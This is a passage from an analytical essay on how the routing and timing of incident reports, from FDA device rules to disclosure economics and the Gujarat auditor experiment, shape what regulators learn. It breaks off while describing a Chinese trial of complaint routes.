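# How the routing and sequencing of incident reports shapes what regulators learn

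## The routes an incident report can take to a regulator

Incident reporting means telling a responsible body that a product or system has caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug companies have done it for decades. China and the European Union have also adopted reporting duties for general-purpose artificial intelligence, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Wei and Heim define incidents to include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

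Regulators depend on incident reports because they are rarely present when a product fails. Whoever sees the failure can tell the manufacturer, the regulator, both at once, or an outside body. A report's sequencing is the order in which these parties learn of the incident and the time between one party learning and the next. Most of the possible sequences appear in the American rules on medical devices, in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first applied these rules to manufacturers and importers in December 1984. Congress extended them to hospitals with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, according to the FDA's history of the regulation.

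### One pump, three outcomes

Suppose that on Monday 2 March 2026 an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, runs too fast in an American hospital. The patient's heart nearly stops, but staff revive them. By evening, a nurse suspects the pump. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines this as a serious injury because it threatened the patient's life. An injury also qualifies if it causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage.

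The hospital now has ten working days to report the serious injury to the manufacturer. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the report goes to the agency only if the hospital does not know who made the device. The eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, requires, among other things, the date of the event, the date the hospital became aware of it, the pump's model and serial number, standard codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, and a description in plain words. The hospital does not have to investigate beyond what it can reasonably find out in-house.

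If the hospital uses all its time, the manufacturer hears about the injury on 16 March and then has 30 calendar days, until 15 April, to tell the FDA. That period starts when any employee learns of the event, even a sales representative who gets a phone call. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the company to obtain any information the hospital left out, investigate the event and evaluate its cause. The company's report to the FDA includes the hospital's information, with any corrections. So even if the hospital and the manufacturer both meet their deadlines, the FDA may first read about the injury 44 days after it happened, in a report written by the pump's maker.

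A shorter limit of five working days applies when the company becomes aware that an event requires remedial action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public ...", or when the FDA has asked in writing for quick reports on that kind of event. Without such a request, the timing depends largely on the company's own judgement, because the five days start when the company recognises that it has to act, which may be later than when it learns of the injury.

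The outcome for the patient changes the route, even though the fault in the pump is the same.

| What happened to the patient | Whom the hospital must tell | When the FDA must hear, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Death | FDA and manufacturer, by 16 March | 16 March, from the hospital |
| Serious injury | Manufacturer, by 16 March | 15 April, from the manufacturer |
| No harm, because a nurse caught the fault | Nobody | Within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of it, if it ever does and if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure |

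Information about an incident can also reach the FDA in two ways that bypass the manufacturer. Each hospital that has filed reports must send the FDA an annual summary by 1 January, briefly describing every reportable event, including those it reported only to a manufacturer. For the pump, this gives the FDA a short second account from the hospital about ten months after the injury. Anyone may also report to the FDA directly. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* invites doctors, patients and carers to report through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting programme, online or by post, fax or telephone. Doctors in private practice have no duty to report, because the definition of facilities that must report excludes physicians' offices.

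### Four routes

The report of the serious injury took the company-first route, in which the maker of the product learns of an incident first and then reports it to the regulator. The same order is customary in software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately before anyone else.

In the regulator-first route, the person who saw or suffered the incident reports straight to the regulator, as when a patient writes to MedWatch. In the parallel route, the company and the regulator receive the same report at the same time. Reports of hospital deaths take this route, and importers of foreign devices use it for serious injuries too. The eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires them to send their report to the FDA and a copy to the manufacturer.

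In the third-party route, the report goes to a body that is neither the company nor the enforcing regulator. One example is the AI Incident Database, whose editors filter submissions from the public and publish the result. An older example comes from American aviation, where NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects confidential reports from pilots.

All of these routes except the third-party one are open to someone who sees a medical device fail in an American hospital, but most reports come from manufacturers. They file 96.5% of the reports in the FDA's public device database, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026). Healthcare facilities file about 0.5%, and voluntary reporters, including doctors and patients, file about 0.7%. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, so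 at those rates about 10,000 would come from healthcare facilities and 14,000 from voluntary reporters.

These are shares of reports, and one incident can produce several. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all describe one event, the FDA's *MDR Data Files* hold four records of it. Some of the manufacturers' 96.5% therefore duplicates what a hospital had already sent. Even so, manufacturers write almost everything the FDA reads about failing devices. The imbalance is smaller in Israel, where importers and distributors who hold the product registrations file 70–80% of reports and healthcare institutions file 3.3–8.6%.

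### Where a report can fail

Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. A pump that runs slightly fast may never draw attention, and in a patient's home there may be no trained person to see it.

Someone then has to recognise the incident as a problem with the product. Patients in hospital deteriorate for many reasons, so staff may blame the illness and not suspect the pump. Even clinicians who notice a problem may not report it. Mishali and colleagues list unclear reporting channels, poor awareness of the duty to report, too little training and lack of time as likely reasons why clinicians report so little.

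The company or hospital next judges the incident against the reporting threshold, the legal test for whether an incident must be reported. The threshold in Part 803 looks low, because information that "reasonably suggests" the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury is enough, and user error counts as a contribution. But a company or hospital need not report if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person reasonably to conclude that the device was not a cause. The Code of Federal Regulations counts nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified, and a manufacturer can employ all of these. The reasoning goes into a file that FDA staff may inspect on request, but nobody has to send it to them, so a wrong decision not to report does not show up in the FDA's database.

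An incident that passes the test must still be categorized as a death, serious injury or malfunction. The choice depends heavily on what the reporter believes. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report whose text mentions a death should not carry the category "death" unless the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor. Practices also differ between countries. Malfunctions make up 65.3% of American device reports but only 8–10% of adverse events in Israel. Mishali and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to the devices, because the Israeli ministry assigns the category when it enters a report and may count temporary harm as injury. They also suspect that many harmless malfunctions in Israel go unreported, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

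Framing is the reporter's choice of category, cause and wording, which steers how the reader judges the incident. For example, "the pump delivered the drug too fast" and "the rate on the pump was too high for the patient" can describe the same event, but the first directs attention to the pump and the second to the rate chosen for the patient. Framing can be honest, and it can also consist of saying very little. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that 38% of the summary reports in a recent BMJ study listed "insufficient information" as the device problem.

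Finally, a complete and fair report can still arrive too late for the regulator to use. The health journalists' association AHCJ reports that a team led by Alexander Everhart found that manufacturers filed only 71% of their reports within the 30-day limit.

Failures at the early steps, up to the threshold, keep an incident from reaching the regulator. The underreporting rate is the share of reportable incidents that never arrive. Failures of category, wording and timing alter the report but still let it through, and they are harder to see in a database because the report is still counted.

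Underreporting would be tolerable if it were uniform, because a regulator that knew it received one in five incidents, whatever the product or harm, could multiply its count by five. Selective reporting is underreporting or delay that depends on how much the incident would damage the reporter, and no single multiplier corrects for it. Most of the suspicion about company-first reporting concerns selective reporting, since the company is the party a report could damage.

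### Three dates

Three dates describe the timing of any incident report: when the incident happened, when the company became aware of it, and when the regulator was told. The FDA's database has had a field for each. For the pump they would read 2 March, 16 March and 15 April. (The database is MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. The FDA planned to replace it by the end of May 2026 with a system that covers all the products it regulates.)

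The dates define two gaps. The first, between the event and the company learning of it, depends on hospitals, patients and the company's own complaint lines. Only the company controls the second, between learning of the event and reporting it to the regulator. The 30-day limit applies only to this second gap, so a manufacturer can meet every deadline while the FDA learns of injuries six months after they happened.

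The middle date also has a weakness as evidence, because the manufacturer supplies it. If a hospital recorded the day it sent its report, that record provides an outside check, but for a telephone complaint, the company's files may hold the only record.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose one kind of pump is involved in 1,000 incidents, all of which should reach the regulator. In the 200 severe incidents, a patient is seriously injured. The other 800 are mild incidents, in which the pump malfunctions without hurting anyone but would be likely to hurt someone if the malfunction happened again. All the pass rates here are made up to show how the arithmetic works.

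On either route, hospital staff notice 90% of the severe incidents and half of the mild ones. Of those they notice, they connect 80% of the severe incidents and half of the mild ones with the pump. In the company-first chain, staff then tell the manufacturer about 75% of the severe incidents they have recognised and 50% of the mild ones, since a call may bring a replacement pump. The manufacturer forwards 90% of the mild reports but only 75% of the severe ones, because it has convinced itself that the illness was to blame in the rest. In the regulator-first chain, staff report directly to the regulator on a government form. Filling it in brings them no immediate benefit, and they do so for 50% of the severe incidents and 10% of the mild ones.

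| Stage | Severe | Mild | Total | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Staff notice | 180 | 400 | 580 | 31% |
| Staff connect them with the pump | 144 | 200 | 344 | 42% |
| Company-first: staff tell the company | 108 | 100 | 208 | 52% |
| Company-first: the regulator receives | 81 | 90 | 171 | 47% |
| Regulator-first: the regulator receives | 72 | 20 | 92 | 78% |

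On these numbers, the company-first route delivers nearly twice as many reports as direct reporting by hospitals, and slightly more reports of severe incidents. It also makes the pump look safer, because a little under half of its reports concern serious injury, compared with nearly four in five when hospitals report directly. The true figure is one in five, but a regulator could not work that out from the reports it receives by either route.

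If the company forwards only half of the severe reports, the regulator receives 54 severe and 90 mild reports, 144 in all. The direct route delivers 92, so anyone who compares only the totals will still prefer the company-first chain, even though it now delivers a quarter fewer severe reports than the direct route (54 against 72).

Let *a* be the share of recognised severe incidents that staff tell the company, *f* the share of those that the company forwards to the regulator, and *b* the share that staff would tell the regulator directly. The regulator learns of more of the severe incidents through the company-first route than through direct reporting when *a* × *f* is greater than *b*. If *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.5, the company has to forward more than two thirds of the reports it receives for its route to bring in more. Much of the disagreement about routes is about the size of these three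 numbers, and *f* is especially hard to measure because the company holds the reports it did not forward.

A parallel route would remove *f*. If every report that staff now send to the company went to the regulator at the same time, the regulator would receive reports of 108 severe incidents and 100 mild ones. But *a* might fall below 0.75, because staff who know that a regulator is reading may hesitate to make a report they would readily have sent to the company alone.

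### What each recipient can do with a report

The best argument for reporting to the manufacturer first is that it can find out what went wrong. If an infusion pump fails, the manufacturer has the design documents and production records, can take the pump back and test it, and can change the pumps it makes next. A hospital can report that the pump delivered a drug too fast, but it usually can't explain why, and a regulator that receives two million reports a year will examine few pumps itself.

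A regulator receives reports from every maker, so it can compare them and see, for example, that three brands with the same supplier fail in the same way. None of the three companies could see this from its own complaints. The FDA says it uses its pooled reports this way, to find patterns or clusters that may point to unknown risks.

A regulator that receives reports from many companies can compare them reliably only if about the same share of each company's incidents gets reported. The FDA warns against using device reports to compare rates of harm between devices, because incidents go unreported and nobody knows how often each device is in use. A company that reports every incident will look worse than a competitor that has just as many but reports half of them. When reports go to the company first, each company influences what share of its incidents reaches the regulator.

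Direct and parallel reports bring in witnesses the company might never have heard from. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of US records of wildlife strikes on aircraft and added information to another 7% that other people had also reported. The drawback is that regulators receive duplicate reports and many raw accounts of incidents that nobody has yet diagnosed.

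Another advantage of third parties is that they cannot punish those who report to them. Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents and holding companies to account tend to call for opposite designs, since people who report voluntarily will hold back if the recipient can fine them. Third parties avoid that problem, but according to Wei and Heim, the independent AI databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

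### Incidents inside an AI company

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or operating websites, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model, often before release, to learn what the model can do and how it behaves.

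Every route above begins with someone at the hospital, outside the company that made the pump. In an internal evaluation, the developer's own staff run the model, watch it and keep the logs, so the company is the maker, the user and usually the only witness. The regulator-first route is then available only if an employee goes to the regulator, or if the agent does something beyond the company's own computers and someone outside the company notices.

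## What theory predicts when an interested party hears first

A company that hears of an incident before the regulator can forward it, delay it, reword it or keep it. Economists have modelled choices like this since the early 1980s, mostly with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The pump example used an invented number for the share of severe reports that the manufacturer forwarded, and these models give reasons to expect that share to be high or low.

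### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box that holds from zero to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many. The seller can say as much or as little as they like but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free.

If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average boxes, they would pay for 50 apples, and every seller with more than 50 would gain by saying so. Only sellers with 50 or fewer would then stay silent, so buyers would pay them for about 25, and those with more than 25 would say so too. This repeats until a silent seller gets nothing, a process economists call unravelling. For the same reason, buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

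In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party selectively gives data to a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The firm can withhold any piece of data but cannot falsify it. The regulator assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best by disclosing everything relevant.

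If real regulators and companies behaved this way, it would hardly matter who heard of an incident first. Regulators would assume the worst about a pump maker that filed no reports, so every company with a better record would disclose it.

Both economists pointed out that the result needs strong assumptions. Milgrom's regulator must be able to check each fact in the report and also the claim "I have reported everything I know". Grossman wrote that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also accepted that a legal duty to disclose could help a buyer who "literally has no idea of what to ask". A regulator facing a fault nobody has seen before is in that position. But he warned that a very broad duty, backed by lawsuits, leads sellers to disclose so much that the important facts get lost.

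A regulator's limited reading time causes another problem. Suppose a company has 20 test results and the regulator has time to read only five. Milgrom showed that the company may always send the five most favourable. The regulator correctly assumes that the other 15 are no better than the worst of the five, but it cannot tell how much worse they are.

### When the regulator cannot tell whether the company knew

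In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news that would move their share price. One of his answers was that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether silence comes from ignorance or concealment, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

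An example with invented numbers shows how much an interested party can hide. Suppose 100 pump models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 75 of their makers know their own score. Every maker wants the regulator to think its pump is as safe as possible. In equilibrium, makers that know their score is above 33 disclose it and the rest stay silent. The silent group then consists of 25 makers that don't know their scores, which average 50, and 25 that are hiding scores averaging about 17. The group's overall average is 33, so a maker with a score of 30 looks slightly better if it stays silent.

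In this example, a third of the informed makers still hide their scores even though the regulator reasons correctly. If *p* is the share of makers that know their score, the cut-off is 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). When 96 of the 100 makers know their scores, the cut-off falls to about 17, and 16 of them stay silent alongside the four that don't know theirs. Concealment disappears only as *p* approaches one.

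Incident reporting fits Dye's assumptions better than Grossman's. Most devices cause no incident in most weeks, and when one does, the hospital may never tell the manufacturer. A regulator therefore learns little when a manufacturer reports nothing. If a hospital can show that it told the manufacturer about an incident on 16 March, the manufacturer can no longer plausibly claim not to have known, and the regulator can again treat its silence as a sign of bad news.

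A legal duty to report does not always stop an interested party from withholding bad news. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, added such a duty to the model. An investigator uncovers concealment with probability *q*, and the seller then pays the buyer damages of β times the overpayment. If the seller keeps the original price, concealing bad news is still profitable on average when *q* × β is below one. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, damages would have to exceed five times the overpayment to change the seller's decision.

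More surprisingly, Dye found that over a wide range of conditions, heavier damages make sellers disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, so sellers gain more by staying silent. I would not apply this finding to regulators' fines, because a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate buyers and so doesn't raise the price they will pay for a silent company's product.

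### Adding a second reporter

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), examined when a decision-maker can learn the truth from interested parties who can withhold evidence but not fake it. One party may be enough if the decision-maker is sceptical, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, adding more parties does not help in general, but it does when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that one party wants to hide is then one that another wants to reveal.

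A hospital and a pump maker have opposing interests when the question is whether the nurse or the pump was at fault, so each has a reason to supply evidence against the other. Their interests conflict less if a confusing screen and a careless setting both contributed. Both may then fear a lawsuit from the patient and prefer to blame the illness.

Nurses and manufacturers also know different things about an incident. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on interested parties when they are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting to try it. A nurse who saw a pump run fast has not seen its design files. The manufacturer has those files but may risk very little by slanting its account of the cause.

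Gathering evidence also costs money, which is an argument for hearing from the company alone. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* considers experts who pay for information and can then hide it. Each expert may gather less when others are gathering too, so a decision-maker may do better with a single biased expert, even if another with the opposite bias is available. A manufacturer may therefore have a stronger reason to take the pump apart if it expects to be the regulator's only source.

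### When a company gains by reporting itself

The disclosure models mostly concern a company's reputation with its reader. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, looked at punishment. In their model, a party that has caused harm can report it and pay a certain penalty *r*. If it stays silent, the authority examines it with probability *p*, discovers the harm and imposes a larger penalty *s*. Silence costs nothing with probability 1 − *p* and *s* with probability *p*, so its average cost is *p* × *s*. A party that cares only about average cost reports when

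*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

The same condition holds for accidents, where the party took a risk and harm happened to follow.

Suppose reporting an injury costs a pump maker $1 million and being caught hiding it costs $10 million. The company reports if the chance of being caught is at least 10%. If the regulator relies on inspections that uncover 5% of hidden injuries, hiding an injury costs $500,000 on average, so the company keeps quiet.

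Suppose hospital staff can also report directly to the regulator, and do so for one injury in five, independently of the inspections. The regulator then misses a hidden injury only when both sources fail, which happens 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time. The chance of being caught rises to 24%, and hiding an injury costs the company $2.4 million on average, so it reports. Staff would need to report only about 5.3% of injuries directly to raise the chance above 10%. A direct route can therefore be valuable even if it brings in few reports, because it changes what the company reports. This works only if the regulator compares the two sets of reports and the company expects it to.

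In practice, *r* includes more than a government penalty. A report can lead to a recall, lost sales and lawsuits, and these costs are probably larger for worse incidents. If reporting a severe injury costs $3 million, the company in the example hides it even at a 24% chance of being caught. But severe injuries are also more likely to become known by other means. If the chance of being caught is 40%, the expected cost of hiding the injury is $4 million, and the company reports it. Selective reporting depends on whether the cost of reporting rises faster with severity than the expected cost of concealment, and the model doesn't show which rises faster.

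Kaplow and Shavell's main conclusion favours self-reporting. If the authority sets the penalty for offenders who confess (*r*) equal to the probability of being caught (*p*) times the penalty for those who are caught (*s*), offenders face the same average penalty as they would without self-reporting, so deterrence does not weaken. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill.

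They also extended the model to several grades of harm, which bears on how companies categorize incidents. Suppose the largest possible penalty is $10 million, and a company pays $2 million if it reports a serious injury and $500,000 if it reports a malfunction. Calling an injury a malfunction saves $1.5 million. To remove that incentive, the regulator has to examine about 16% of malfunction reports, since a company that is caught would pay a further $9.5 million. It also has to examine 20% of the companies that report nothing. It need not examine any that report the most serious category, so on this model a regulator that concentrates its checks on those reports is misdirecting them.

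Not everyone reports. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing may be too small, that people may underestimate the penalty or the risk of being caught, and that some do not know they have done anything reportable. Others have good reason to think nobody will find out. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the ideal discount is largest in such cases. It is 95% of the full penalty when the chance of detection is 5%. If only a company's own staff witnessed an incident, the chance may be close to zero, and almost any disadvantage to reporting is then enough to keep the company from doing it.

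### Messages passed along a chain

On the company-first route, a nurse's account may pass through a hospital risk manager, a sales representative and the manufacturer's complaints department before anyone at the regulator reads it. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) modelled a chain in which everyone may want to influence the final decision. "Cheap talk" means that people can send any message without penalty and nobody can verify it. In their model, when nobody in the chain chooses messages at random, intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference. Under those assumptions, a regulator would learn at least as much by hearing from the nurse directly.

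But Ambrus and colleagues also found that neither conclusion holds in general once participants randomize. The resulting noise can make people more candid, because no single admission is certain to provoke a reaction. A company could therefore improve communication by relaying a witness's report to the regulator, although the model does not show that real companies do so.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain of intermediaries who can conceal some or all of what they receive. When the person at the top has only two options, such as ordering a recall or not, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through, however long the chain is. Adding another honest reviewer to a company's complaints process may therefore change nothing if that reviewer is not pivotal.

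A company that forwards plenty of bad news may still be filtering it. *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries* (Li, 2007) describes biased intermediaries who also want to look objective, and who pass on a sender's information selectively to serve their own agenda. A manufacturer in that position could forward hundreds of reports of awkward but harmless malfunctions and hold back the few injury reports that might lead to a recall, so the volume of its reports would be poor evidence of its honesty.

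Even a neutral intermediary may be unable to get firms to share what they know. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses whether firms can share unverifiable information through a mediator. In some settings no informative communication is possible, and firms that would have agreed in advance to share may refuse once they know what their information is. This is a reason for a third-party reporting route to sign companies up before they have incidents to hide.

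### When bad news comes out

A company can also delay its report. Suppose a pump manufacturer has reached its reporting deadline and could spend another month investigating. Reporting now costs $1 million, but there is a 30% chance that the investigation will show the pump was not at fault and make the report unnecessary, so waiting saves $300,000 on average. If the regulator hears from someone else during that month, the delay costs the company an extra $10 million. The company waits if the risk of that is 2%, which makes the expected cost $200,000, but reports if the risk is 4%, which makes it $400,000. Delay should therefore be most common when the cause is uncertain and few outsiders know about the incident.

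Outside news can also lead a company to release reports it had decided to hide. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), managers may release information they had withheld after investors independently learn bad news, because the information shows that matters are less bad than investors fear. In the example of the 100 pumps, a maker with a score of 30 stays silent while the regulator rates silent makers at 33. If a newspaper story lowers that rating to 20, the maker does better by disclosing its 30.

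A company's disclosure can also prompt its competitors to disclose. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, note that after Citibank disclosed the extent of defaults on its loans to developing countries, other banks published comparable figures. Waste management companies did the same after one of them, Chambers Development, wrote off costs. Both cases involve announcements to investors, so they show only that disclosures cluster this way in financial markets.

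### Ten reports from a biased filter

Suppose a manufacturer sends a regulator ten reports about its pump. Two concern severe injuries and eight concern mild malfunctions. The naive estimate is that 20% of the pump's incidents are severe.

Suppose also that the manufacturer forwards 90% of mild incidents but only 30% of severe ones. Two severe reports then represent about 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 severe incidents, and eight mild reports represent about 8 / 0.9 = 8.9 mild ones. The corrected estimate of the severe share is 6.7 out of 15.6, or 43%.

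Correcting for the filter can reverse the regulator's decision. Suppose the regulator initially thinks the pump is equally likely to be ordinary, with 20% of its incidents severe, or dangerous, with 50% severe. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator weighs each possibility by how well it predicts the ten reports. Without a filter, an ordinary pump would produce two severe reports in ten far more often than a dangerous one. With the filter, only 7.7% of the reports on an ordinary pump would be severe (0.06 / 0.78), compared with 25% for a dangerous pump (0.15 / 0.60), so the same ten reports make the dangerous pump more likely.

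| | Ordinary pump | Dangerous pump |
|---|---|---|
| Severe share of incidents | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of two severe reports in ten, no filter | 30.2% | 4.4% |
| Chance of two severe reports in ten, with the filter | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Regulator's belief if it ignores the filter | 87% | 13% |
| Regulator's belief if it corrects for the filter | 33% | 67% |

After reading the same ten reports, the naive regulator is fairly confident that the pump is ordinary, while the careful one is inclined to think it is dangerous. More reports of the same kind would not help the naive regulator. If it received a thousand, 200 of them severe, it would wrongly become almost certain that the pump is ordinary.

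The careful regulator still needs to know the forwarding rates. If the company forwards 60% of severe incidents, the corrected estimate is 27%. If it forwards 10%, the estimate is 69%. The regulator can't tell from the ten reports which case it is in, but it can get a rough idea from a second reporting route. If hospitals independently told the regulator about 20 severe incidents and the company had reported six of them, the regulator could estimate a forwarding rate of 30%, provided those 20 were typical.

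### Predictions to check against the evidence

Some of these results predict patterns that experiments, reporting data or investigations could confirm or contradict. The last three favour telling the company first.

1. Manufacturers should report deaths more completely and promptly than serious injuries, because American hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths themselves.
2. Late reports should cluster after a news story, a lawsuit or a competitor's recall, and some should concern incidents the company had known about for months.
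3. Companies should report more reliably when someone outside holds dated proof that they knew.
4. Where regulators rarely check malfunction reports, some of those reports should turn out to describe injuries.
5. Reducing the penalty for prompt self-reporting should bring in more reports without making companies less careful.
6. Manufacturers should explain the causes of incidents better than direct reporters can, and they should investigate less once other parties also supply evidence to the regulator.
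7. Witnesses should tell a company things they would not tell a regulator, and should say less once the regulator receives a copy.

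## Experiments on who reports and who speaks first

To test these predictions, researchers must change who reports while the facts stay the same, and they must be able to check the facts independently. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in Gujarat, India, that did both. The trial covered routine pollution audits, which differ from incident reports in important ways, but it shows what a regulator learns when the reporter depends on the company for income, and what changes when that dependence ends.

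### Auditors who worked for the plants they checked

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and the Board could close a plant that broke the rules.

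Nobody involved trusted the audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half at random and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollutant readings in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.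 The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the remaining plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both sets of rules.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, by re-check | 56% | 62% |
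| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, by auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Airborne particles: readings just under the limit, by re-check | 19% | 14% |
| Airborne particles: readings just under the limit, by auditor | 73% | 39% |

Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules. The false readings clustered just below the limit ("just under" in the table means between 75% and 100% of it), presumably because a reading just within the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

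These figures also give a rough forwarding rate, which had to be invented for the pump maker. At plants that hired their own auditors, the re-checks found 44% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported about 16%. If the reported violations were real, the regulator learned of a little over a third of the violations at these plants, compared with about 86% under the new rules.

The new scheme paid more, so better auditors may have volunteered for it. The researchers could account for this by comparing each firm with itself, because some audit firms, 15 of them in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. Auditors in Gujarat thus became much more accurate when someone else paid them and checked their work. This counts against an older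 argument, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of public policies, puts the reduction at 28%. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, however, because almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports changed what plants did only where the Board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

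The trial changed several things at once, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Two results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently been through a surprise re-check also became more accurate at plants that had hired them. Both results are weaker than the main one, because the researchers did not assign accuracy pay at random and chose some of the re-checked plants for other reasons. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work as well alone. Without re-checks, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a good report, however generous the official fee.

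Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any say. India's national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### What carries over to incident reports

An audit is due on a known date and there is always something to measure, whereas a missing incident report may only mean that nothing happened. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence about the accuracy of submitted reports, but much weaker evidence about whether incidents get reported at all.

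The experiment's limited evidence on missing reports is discouraging. In the first year, 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit, compared with 26% of the others. Over the two years, the new rules made auditors more honest but had no statistically significant effect on whether plants submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, among plants that hired their own auditors, especially dirty ones were not submitting audits. Those plants had a reason to report selectively, because the Board tended to reserve its harshest penalties for the worst readings.

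The finding about dependence probably applies to device manufacturers' incident reports too. Gujarat's auditors were outside firms that could lose their certificates, yet they still skewed their figures to suit clients who could replace them. The manufacturer's own employees write these reports, so they depend on it even more. But complaints staff who blame the patient's illness may believe what they write, while an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Paying for accuracy would do less to prevent such honest mistakes.

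The re-checks carry over most directly. A regulator could draw a random sample of hospital records, look for injuries that involved a device, and check how many the manufacturer had reported and in which category. The Gujarat results also suggest looking for false entries just on the harmless side of a legal threshold. For medical devices, those would be malfunction reports whose text describes something close to an injury.

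### Telling the company, the regulator or the public

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) came closer to varying the route itself. China's environment ministry automatically monitors 24,620 major polluting plants and publishes their hourly emissions. For eight months in 2020, whenever certain plants broke an emissions limit, volunteers complained by a route the researchers had picked at random for that plant.

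Some volunteers complained privately to the local regulator, through a direct message, a government website or a hotline. Others telephoned the company. For some plants, volunteers did both, which resembles the parallel route. Another group complained publicly on the social media platform Weibo and tagged the regulator's account. About one plant in seven was in a control group, and the volunteers did not complain about its violations.

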